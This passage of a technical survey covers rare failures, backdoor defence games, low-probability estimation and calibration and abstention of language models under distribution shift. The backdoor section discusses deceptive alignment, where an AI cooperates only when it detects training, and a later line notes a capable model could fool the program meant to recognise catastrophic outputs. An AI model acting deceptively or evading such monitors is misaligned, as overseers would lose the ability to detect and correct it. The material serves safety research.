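None of this limits the error on a particular day. The criterion rules out unlimited profit but allows any finite profit, so a logical inductor would still be one if its prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense. An optimal polynomial-time estimator has a similar weakness at small sizes. For logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function gives a bound on how long it takes for the price of a given provable sentence to stay above, say, 99 cents. If such a function existed for every price level below $1, one could decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a day after the function's bound when the price was still below the chosen level. An unprovable sentence must have such a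 day for some level, because its price eventually stays below some limit under $1. But no algorithm can decide provability in general. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Using regret instead would not solve the problem, because the answers to hard computations can arrive long after the predictions. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, give an example with fair coins. A forecaster predicts the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and sees each coin's result only after making all its predictions for that coin. The best forecast is always 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4 each time, so the total loss after four coins and 1,111 predictions is about 278. If the fourth coin lands heads, a gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has a total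 loss of at most 111, even if the first three coins landed tails. The best possible forecaster therefore has a regret of at least 15 percent of the number of predictions, and the same happens each time a new coin lands heads.

The paper's own algorithm avoids this by comparing forecasters on widely spaced predictions, so that each coin counts about once. It eventually predicts as well as any optimal forecaster available to it, but the bounds on how long this takes are very weak. In the coin example, the first 1,111,111 predictions involve only seven coins, so they provide seven independent tests.

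## Rare failures that average error does not show

Average loss, regret and mistake bounds all add up harm over many predictions. That works well for a spam filter, where one more lost message matters little, but much less well for a program that controls a chemical plant, where a single wrong output could cause damage that no number of good outputs makes up for.

### What random tests can establish

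Suppose a predictor passes 10,000 independent random tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)^10,000, which is at least 5 percent for every q up to about 0.0003. At 95 percent confidence, the tests therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. When no test fails, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Expected failures in ten million uses at that rate |
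|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in ten million | 1 |
| 600 million | 5 in a billion | 0.05 |

Only the last row gives good reason to expect no failures, and it requires 60 times as many tests as uses. These figures also hold only if the tests and the uses have the same input distribution. If density ratios can reach 8, as in the four-group example, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 in testing can become 24 in 10,000 in use.

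### Adding a worst-case term

One response is to change the objective. Let ℓ(x) be a predictor's ordinary loss on input x, and let c(x) be 1 if its output on x would cause irreversible damage and 0 otherwise. We can then look for the predictor with the lowest value of

E[ℓ(x)] + λ · max c(x),

where the mean is over the input distribution, the maximum is over all possible inputs, and λ is the weight given to damage.

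Suppose predictor 1 has an ordinary loss of 0.01 but causes damage on one input in a billion. Predictor 2 is more cautious, so its ordinary loss is 0.03, but it never causes damage. With λ equal to one million, damage adds only 0.001 to predictor 1's average loss, so predictor 1 has the lower average loss, 0.011 compared with 0.03. With the worst-case term, predictor 1 scores 1,000,000.01 and predictor 2 still scores 0.03.

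The maximum doesn't depend on the input distribution, so a predictor that never causes damage will not start to do so when the inputs change. Never causing damage is a weaker requirement than being right on every input, because the predictor can still make ordinary mistakes. It may be able to meet this requirement by staying well away from dangerous outputs.

Checking the requirement is much harder. A million random tests would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure in predictor 1, and a billion would have a 63 percent chance. If the only dangerous input were one 100-bit string, random testing would have almost no chance of finding it.

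People often search for inputs on which a model fails and add them to the training data, which is called adversarial training. But Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that training against one search method generally gives little protection against others. Cryptographic results also show that a model can fail on inputs that no efficient algorithm can find.

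### Recognising an altered input when it arrives

A defender who can't find a faulty input in advance may still be able to recognise it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses an input distribution D and a function f from a known class.
2. A random draw from D gives one input x*, called the trigger.
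3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*. The defender can read the function's full description and must say which pair it is.

A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method of defence wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

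The order of the first two steps is essential. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one n-bit string. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, f could output 1 only at x*, and f* only at some other random string. In both cases, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at a random string, together with an unrelated random input, so no defender could do better than guess. The attacker would have removed unusual behavior at x* instead of inserting it.

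With unlimited computing time, whether defence works depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is the larger of one half and 1 minus a constant times dε. Defence therefore works when ε is well below 1/d.

In their method, the defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new predictor on them, and checks whether it agrees with the function on the given input. Suppose d is 10 and ε is one in a million. A training set of about 200,000 inputs has at most a 20 percent chance of including any input where f and f* differ. If it includes none, the new predictor has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being wrong about f at the given input. The defender repeats this with 2,000 fresh training sets and takes a majority vote. The bounds in the proof then put the defender's chance of losing the game below 0.02 percent.

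When ε is about 1/d, the attacker can spread D evenly over d points that the class shatters and change only the trigger's label. The result is another function in the class that looks as ordinary as f.

### Defence with limited time

The learning method behind this theorem takes exponential time, but an efficient PAC learner can replace it. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, as long as ε is below one over some polynomial.

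The converse is false if all algorithms can query a random oracle. A counterexample is a class of 2^n functions whose values all come from separate queries to the oracle. Any two of them almost certainly differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose. But an efficient learner can't predict the functions' values on new inputs. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions give a similar example without an oracle.

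Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. Suppose inputs are uniform and the trees have at most 1,000 leaves. A leaf at depth k receives one input in 2^k, so a random input reaches a leaf deeper than 30 with probability at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million. The trigger is a random input, so it almost certainly reaches a leaf at depth 30 or less in the original tree.

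Let the trigger's depths in the original and altered trees be a and b. Any input that matches the trigger on the features tested along both paths reaches the same leaf as the trigger in each tree. There are at most a + b such features, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of inputs. If ε is below 2^(−60), a + b must be more than 60, so b is more than 30. The defender can therefore flag every input that reaches a leaf deeper than 30 in the altered tree. This requires only one run of the tree and no training data, whereas nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn such trees from random examples.

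This defence is "mechanistic" because it uses how the tree computes its answer. Similar checks can fail for other kinds of function. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on only one input. Every gate in the formula receives every pattern of values at least an eighth of the time, so that input can't be recognised by an unusual pattern at any single gate.

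For polynomial-size circuits in general, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even if f* differs from f on just one input. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites programs so that no efficient observer can tell apart the rewritten versions of two equally long programs with the same behaviour. However, a defender who also knew the secret key used to build f* could easily recognise the trigger, so information about how a model was made can make efficient defence possible.

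Christiano and colleagues intend the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. They point out that the analogy is flawed because nothing forces such a system to fail on a randomly chosen input. They also find defences based on retraining unsatisfying against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive system in the first place.

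### Rare outputs of small language models

Another approach is to estimate how likely a failure is, even if it never appears in ordinary tests. Wu and Hilton call this low probability estimation. In 2024 they tested it on transformer language models with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a failure when a particular token (a word or piece of a word) was the model's first choice for the next token.

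The experiments used eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, with each input token drawn independently. For each model and distribution, the targets were 256 tokens whose probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to give useful estimates.

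Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution q that makes the event more common than it is under the original distribution p. To correct for the change, each input x that produces the event counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose an event has probability one in a million under p, and q makes every input that causes it 10,000 times as likely. In 10,000 draws from q, the event should occur about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as 1/10,000, so the estimate is 100/(10,000 × 10,000), or one in a million. In 10,000 draws from p, the event would probably not occur.

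The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. The better one splits each internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Recombining the parts across inputs then turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Wu and Hilton scored these methods with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. Under squared error, always answering zero would look nearly perfect, because it is off by at most 10^(−5). Their loss is about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and about 1.4 for one ten times too high.

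Both importance sampling methods did better than both extrapolation methods. The simpler extrapolation method, which fits a bell curve, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The importance sampling method that adjusts each token's probability separately did better on smaller models, and the one that takes a random walk through whole inputs did better on larger ones.

But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, which can be infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with 256-bit outputs. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but treating the outputs as random gives an estimated probability of 2^(−256).

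A newer paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), proposes another family of losses and breaks the event into stages. It multiplies the probabilities of reaching each score level from the one before. Nine stages with a probability of 10 percent each would give the whole event a probability of one in a billion, but each stage is common enough to sample.

### Estimates from structure

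The Alignment Research Center, the AI safety organisation behind both 2024 papers, wants to estimate a model's average behaviour from its weights. Its *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain over sampling with a program that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. If each condition has probability one in a million and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−18). Direct sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find this, but about three million runs are enough to estimate each condition's probability separately.

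The Alignment Research Center had earlier described a more general tool, the heuristic estimator. This is a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical quantity Y and a set of arguments Π and returns a best guess, G(Y | Π). The center's *Research update* gives the example of adding up the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no arguments, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If a calculation shows that the first of these digits is 5, the guess rises to 90.5. If another then shows that the second is 4, the guess returns to 90.

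A good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In one version of this condition, G's current estimate of a quantity should equal its current estimate of what it will output for that quantity after receiving more arguments. A stronger condition, which resembles the orthogonality of optimal estimators, requires G's errors to be uncorrelated with its other estimates. But both conditions apply G to its own outputs, so checking whether G meets them relies on G's own estimates.

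The researchers therefore tried accuracy conditions, which use actual averages over a distribution of quantities. The simplest is

E[Y − G(Y | Π)] = 0,

where the mean is over quantities Y from the distribution, given the arguments Π. They met obstacles even with small, simple sets of arguments, both for the expected product of correlated Gaussian variables and for the permanent of a matrix (a relative of the determinant in which every term has a plus sign). They rejected accuracy as the right formalisation and left open what should replace it.

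### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the organisation adopted a more concrete goal. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a model with parameters θ, where x is a random input and c is a random context that the estimator can see. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ a short explanation π, such that for every tolerance ε:

- G takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the model.
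- Its squared error, averaged over contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the model's output. Sampling with 1/ε² runs achieves the same.
- G is mechanistic, meaning roughly that it reasons from the model's structure and never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

The explanation can be about as long as θ. Without the contexts, the explanation could contain the answer itself. In another version of the conjecture, a second algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation in about the time training takes.

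The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains the third condition with the Liouville function λ(i). λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 otherwise. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ(i) over the numbers up to 2^30.

Suppose we compute 1,000 values and they add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator might instead assume that the signs behave like independent coin flips. The known values then give no information about the rest, so its estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. If the assumption is right, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so this estimate is far better than 0.04.

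Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to zero, but not that the signs are independent in the required sense. An estimate that assumes this independence can be very poor if the assumption fails. The organisation claims that any such failure has a structural reason, which an explanation could describe. Suppose a simple argument gives 0.5 for a circuit's average output, but the true value is 0.49. Perhaps only 10 of the circuit's 100 input bits matter. Once the explanation specifies those bits, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of their values and compute the exact average.

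### Random networks

The strongest results so far concern networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for fully connected networks with n units in each layer and independent Gaussian inputs. The algorithm estimates a particular network's mean output from its weights, without running the network on any input.

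It does this by tracking cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. All the higher ones are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from it. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
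2. At each multiplication by a weight matrix, compute the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous values. This step adds no new error.
3. At each activation function, replace the function with a series of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables, and use the first terms to estimate the new cumulants.
4. Continue to the last layer and output the estimated mean.

For a network with one hidden layer, we can calculate the mean output by hand. A unit with weights w₁, ..., w_n receives a Gaussian sum with mean 0 and variance w₁² + ... + w_n². The common ReLU activation replaces negative values with 0, so the unit's mean output is about 0.4 times the sum's standard deviation. Adding up these means, weighted by the last layer's weights, gives the network's exact mean output. In deeper networks the sums are not exactly Gaussian, and the higher cumulants correct for this.

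Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, their method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The result requires ε to be at most about 1/n. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code spends most of its running time on other steps.

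The advantage is greater for rare events. One test estimated the probability that a value in the last layer exceeded 3. Sampling with the same computing budget allowed 5,695 runs, and sampling was worse than always guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The new method's relative error stayed below 30 percent for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, and the method beat every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

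Because the estimates are differentiable, they can also guide training. A network might learn to avoid an event with a high estimated probability without ever encountering it. In a first trial, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method has good guarantees only for random weights.

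### Trained networks and real inputs

Random weights contain no learned structure, so these results do not test the hardest part of the principle. The problems in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* do not test it either, because they have no learned parameters and need no explanation. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks still to be addressed.

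The organisation reported partial progress in 2025 on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained final layer. In these networks, the low-order cumulants may not be the largest, so dropping the higher-order ones can give a poor estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that the organisation's researchers do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving learned structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". A model's finished weights may also hide the structure that an estimator needs (obfuscation), so the organisation plans to record that structure while training creates it.

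The random-network results also assume a known input distribution, but developers know real inputs only through samples. *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes fitting a model of the inputs to these samples, then analysing the network mechanistically on that model. It argues that this is safe because training may have shaped the network to look good, but nothing has shaped the data to deceive anyone. However, samples can miss rare inputs, just as random tests can. A kind of input that makes up 3 in 10,000 uses has a 5 percent chance of being absent from 10,000 samples, and rarer kinds are more likely to be missing. The estimated probability of a failure on such missing inputs then depends on what the fitted model assumes about them.

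An estimate of catastrophic outputs also requires a program that recognises them. *Competing with sampling* warns that a model more capable than this program could find ways to fool it.

Finally, the organisation has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *Competing with sampling* suggests a rough test, which is whether an estimator avoids random sampling, but *A Mike's-Eye View* lets an estimator choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it doesn't generalise from them. Without a definition, nobody can prove or refute the principle as stated, although researchers can still check whether a particular algorithm matches sampling.

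## Trained AI systems outside their training data

An estimate of how often a network will fail is only as good as the model of the network's inputs. The other guarantees also have conditions, and people who deploy a neural network or language model can check only some of them. In the table, "fixed answers" means that the correct answer to each input is the same in training and in use, and "ratio" means the density ratio. The conditions for multicalibration come from Wu and colleagues.

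| Definition | What must be true of the shift | What someone must observe | What is then guaranteed | Can a deployer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio bound | Fixed answers, ratio at most B | Training error | Test error at most B times training error | Rarely: B is hard to estimate, and only test labels can confirm fixed answers |
| PAC or agnostic learning | No shift after learning | Labelled examples from the distribution in use | Error near zero, or near the best in the class | Yes, with new labelled examples |
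| Optimal polynomial-time estimator | Fixed answers, ratio at most B and easy to compute | Training labels | No efficient rival does much better | No: nobody can test every rival |
| Multiaccuracy | Fixed answers, ratio close to one of the tests | Training labels, features that define the groups | Average prediction nearly right | Partly: test inputs give evidence about the ratio, not the answers |
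| Multicalibration | Fixed answers, ratio among the tests | As for multiaccuracy | Predictions stay calibrated | Partly, as for multiaccuracy |
| Multicalibration with outcomes in the tests | Joint ratio of inputs and outcomes among the tests | Labelled data from several environments | Relabelling the outputs gains little | Only with test labels |
| Minimax over a list | New distribution is a mixture of those listed | Labelled examples from each | Worst loss near the lowest available | Partly: group shares are visible, but changes within groups may not be |
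| PQ learning | One function in the class fits both distributions | Training labels, test inputs | Few accepted errors, few training inputs declined | Only how much the learner declines |
| TDS learning | As for PQ learning | As for PQ learning | Low error if the learner accepts | Only whether it accepts |
| Online learning | None, or a limit on the adversary | The true label after each prediction | Few mistakes, or low regret | Yes, but only afterwards |
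| Random testing | Tests and uses have the same distribution | Test results | After n tests without failure, a failure rate below about 3/n | Only by sampling real uses |

For language models, it is a strong assumption that a question's correct answer stays the same. The correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change after an election, and unlabelled inputs don't show such a change.

The conditions on the class are also a problem for large networks. Rejectron, the PQ algorithm, declines inputs on which functions that fit the training data disagree. If a network can fit any labels on the training and test inputs combined, Rejectron could decline every new test input, and the predictor would be useless even though the guarantee would hold.

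Labelled examples from the new distribution avoid most of these problems. In the four-group example, 500 labels would be enough to estimate the 13.4 percent test error to within about 3 points. Without labels from the new distribution, deployers have to rely on patterns that researchers have observed in earlier shifts.

### Benchmarks of natural shifts

WILDS, a 2021 benchmark, collects 10 real-world datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that arise in practice. One dataset tests models on tissue slides from a hospital that is absent from the training data. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that large performance gaps persist under natural shifts, even for methods that do very well on artificial ones.

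Many of those methods had seemed to improve on ordinary training, which minimises the average training loss. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) tested this with DomainBed, a shared set-up for comparing nine algorithms on seven image datasets. Carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best methods on all seven datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* attributes most of the earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation.

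Inconsistency arises partly from how researchers choose a method's settings. A researcher who tunes a method on labelled data from the new environment uses information that someone deploying it usually lacks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing the final model.

These results don't contradict the gains from group-robust training on Waterbirds, where the test images came from the same groups as the training images. DomainBed instead tests models on environments absent from training.

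### Accuracy on the line

A lower training error doesn't guarantee a lower test error. In the four-group example, the more even classifier from the minimax section has a higher training error than the original but a lower test error, 9.0 percent compared with 13.4 percent.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that such reversals were uncommon on several benchmarks. They compared many models on old and new data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs from WILDS, and found that models that were more accurate on old data were also more accurate on new data. The relation held across architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for the tissue slides.

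The relation between accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data is close to a straight line on the probit scale. This scale replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 84 percent becomes 1 and 97.7 percent becomes 2. If the probit value on new data is always half the value on old data, a model with 84 percent accuracy on old data has 69 percent on new data, and a model with 97.7 percent has 84 percent. Models that are more accurate on old data are also more accurate on new data, but they can still lose a lot of accuracy.

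*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses a similar pattern to estimate accuracy without labels. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which two networks agree does too. Measuring agreement takes only unlabelled inputs, so a deployer can fit that line and use it to predict accuracy on the new data.

The method can fail when the networks rely on a misleading feature. In the experiments of *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly when there was no such feature, but was higher than accuracy when there was one. This is probably because two networks misled by the same feature make the same mistakes.

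Label noise can reverse the usual positive correlation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on coloured digits. Some labels were wrong, and the colours usually matched the labels. The new distribution had no wrong labels and a weaker link between colour and digit. Among models that fitted the noisy training data exactly, those with higher accuracy on the training distribution tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. The correlation was positive again when the labels were clean or training stopped early.

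### Groups in which the line reverses

A positive relation over a whole test set can hide the opposite relation in a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such parts with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data. Record each one's accuracy on old data and whether it is right on each new example.
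2. Using some of the models, search for a subset of new examples on which accuracy falls as accuracy on old data rises.
3. Measure the correlation on that subset with models that played no part in the search.

The third step is essential because a search over so many examples could, by chance, reverse the line for the models used in the search. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

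| Task | New examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

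For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all new patients and −0.60 over the 55,000 selected ones. To see how this can happen, suppose model 2 is more accurate than model 1 at the old hospital. At the new hospital, model 1 is 80 percent accurate on three quarters of the patients and model 2 is 77 percent accurate. On the remaining quarter, model 1 is 60 percent accurate and model 2 is 85 percent accurate. Model 2 is then more accurate on average, at 79 percent against 75, even though it is less accurate on the larger group.

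Random subsets of the same sizes kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal weakened but didn't disappear when the search and the final check used different architecture families.

MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75 percent of patients at the second. The correlation between models' accuracy at the first hospital and on the selected patients was −0.60, so accuracy at the first hospital accounts for about 36 percent of the variation among models on those patients. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the published abstract that the usual positive correlation between accuracy on old and new data "can be" an artefact of aggregation,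 but in their preprint they write that it often is.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which link images and text, without training them on these tasks. They found positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00, but warn against reading this as robustness. The old and new data may both have been unfamiliar to these models, or the models may have seen both in training.

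Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a misleading feature, and show that the line then disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still showed the line, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing robustness to misleading features. The X-ray result is evidence against the alternative explanation that harmful shifts are uncommon in practice, because the harm there affected most of the patients without showing up in the average.

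OODSelect needs a label for every new example, so a deployer who has no labels yet can't use it to predict a failure, though it can explain the failure afterwards.

### Confidence after a change of task

A drop in a model's accuracy would do less harm if its confidence dropped too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested 11 language models on a range of reasoning tasks. The models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A model that is underconfident on easy questions can therefore become overconfident when the questions get harder.

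A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores for the possible answers by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose the constant on held-out data, and it may not suit another task. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested the language model Mistral-7B on shifted data and found that scaling removed only part of the model's overconfidence. The paper's own training method brought the model's confidence close to its accuracy.

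Some calibration corrections also work on questions unlike the training data. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on maths problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. This also improved their calibration on difficult science questions (GPQA) and trivia questions (TriviaQA).

Good calibration before a shift in the input distribution doesn't guarantee good calibration after it. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates models without labels, using agreement between their answers. When the calibration and test questions were in different languages, the main method had an average calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw probabilities. A variant that did well without a shift was worse than the raw probabilities when the maths dataset changed.

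A model's confidence can also stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, even when its accuracy falls only slightly. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) altered the prompts of five tasks in ten ways. Rewording lowered accuracy from 98 to 71 percent on one task and from 97 to 92 percent on another. The paper scored how well the probability of an answer predicted whether it was right, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.93. The lowest was for the task whose accuracy fell only to 92 percent, so the probabilities there did not help identify which answers to withhold.

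### Abstention under unseen shifts

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied language models that choose from a numbered list of options, as a program that sorts customer messages might. They mainly used two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, which have about 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The shifts from the training data included new subjects, changes in how often each option was correct, requests that no option covered, and altered lists of options.

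On four reference tasks, the smaller model was right 73.3 percent of the time. On Banking77, which has 77 possible reasons for contacting a bank, it was right 18.4 percent of the time, with a calibration error of 0.47. The larger model's accuracy fell from 91.1 percent on the reference tasks to 55.4 percent on Banking77. Fine-tuning the smaller model on the reference tasks and applying temperature scaling reduced its calibration error on Banking77 to 0.11, but raised its accuracy only to 19.2 percent.

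The abstention method has three steps:

1. Learn a score that predicts errors from signs of uncertainty. The training data come from the reference tasks and two further tasks that stand in for future shifts.
2. On separate labelled data, test thresholds from strict to lenient. A threshold passes if the error rate among answered inputs is below a target with 90 percent confidence.
3. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, abstain on everything.

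If later inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data, the error rate among answered inputs has at least a 90 percent chance of staying below the target. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they count violations of the target instead. The table covers 27 tests, from three training runs on each of nine shifted test sets, with a target error rate of 10 percent. The first two percentages for each model are averages over the test sets.

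| Rule for answering | Small: answered | Small: errors among answers | Small: violations | Large: answered | Large: errors among answers | Large: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Highest probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned uncertainty score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |

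Conformal prediction outputs a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate when there is no distribution shift. Here, the model answers only if the set has a single member. The chosen rate applies to all inputs, so the error rate among answered inputs may differ from the rate at which sets miss the right option.

The second and third rules in the table use the same certification procedure, but on the small model one has 15 violations and the other has 5, so the certificate alone doesn't explain the better result. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single threshold on the highest probability works poorly across tasks with very different numbers of options. Their learned score takes the number of options into account. The violation counts are only a rough guide, because the three runs share test inputs.

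Distance from familiar data by itself ranked errors barely better than chance, since some unfamiliar tasks are easy and the models can be confidently wrong on familiar-looking questions. A change in how often each answer occurred was easy to detect with the right test but did little harm to accuracy. A TDS learner can likewise reject a harmless shift.

No confidence threshold would have made the small model reliable on Banking77. Even among the most confident 5 percent of its decisions, at least 30 percent were wrong. When Saeed and colleagues removed the right option from the list, so that any answer would be wrong, the full system still answered about 60 percent of the time.

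With a target error rate of 5 percent, the full system had no violations, because it abstained on nearly all shifted inputs. Ruling out an error rate of 5 percent with 90 percent confidence takes 45 answered examples with no errors, or more if any are wrong. With 60 to 350 answered examples available, most runs could not certify any threshold.

### Abstention that learns from feedback

A system that receives feedback on its answers can adjust its threshold after a shift. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a program that chooses a new threshold for every question. A language model drafts an answer with a confidence score below 1. If the score reaches the threshold, the program shows the answer and the user marks it right or wrong. Otherwise, it answers "I don't know".

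The guarantee comes from a bound on regret. The main part of the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and α for abstaining, where α is the target error rate. A threshold of 1 always abstains, so its loss over T questions is αT. If the program's loss is no higher than this, then

wrong answers + α · (abstentions) ≤ αT,

so the number of wrong answers is at most α times the number of answers shown. Low regret ensures that the program's loss is at most slightly higher. A small extra penalty for abstaining encourages the program to answer when it can.

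The program also learns about several thresholds from each mark, because every threshold at or below the score would have shown the same answer. With 1,000 thresholds, this reduces the bound on regret by a factor of about 32.

The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing all the earlier rounds, but it is loose. With 30,000 questions, half of them answered, and a target error rate of 10 percent, the formula allows an error rate of about 24 percent at 95 percent confidence.

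In experiments, the program did better than this bound. Lee and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.4 answer questions from TriviaQA, then switched to Natural Questions, a harder set. The program kept the error rate under control, while errors rose sharply for a version that learned about only one threshold at a time. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, supplied the feedback. It agreed with human judges on about 92 percent of answers in a sample, so the measured error rates could be several points off.

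A second experiment mixed the two datasets in fixed proportions over 60,000 questions, again with a target error rate of 10 percent. GPT-5.4's overall error rate was 7.0 percent when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions and 13.8 percent when four fifths did. The error rate within each dataset hardly depended on the mix. It was about 5 to 7 percent on TriviaQA and 16 to 21 percent on Natural Questions. Someone who asked only the harder kind of question would therefore have seen an error rate well above the target, even when the overall rate met it.

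Lee and colleagues also used a language model as the adversary, with a target error rate of 20 percent. The adversary began with hard questions, which made the program abstain more often. It then mixed hard questions that GPT-5.4 answered too confidently with easy ones that GPT-5.4 answered too hesitantly. The error rate still stayed below the target.

### Agents that change their own inputs

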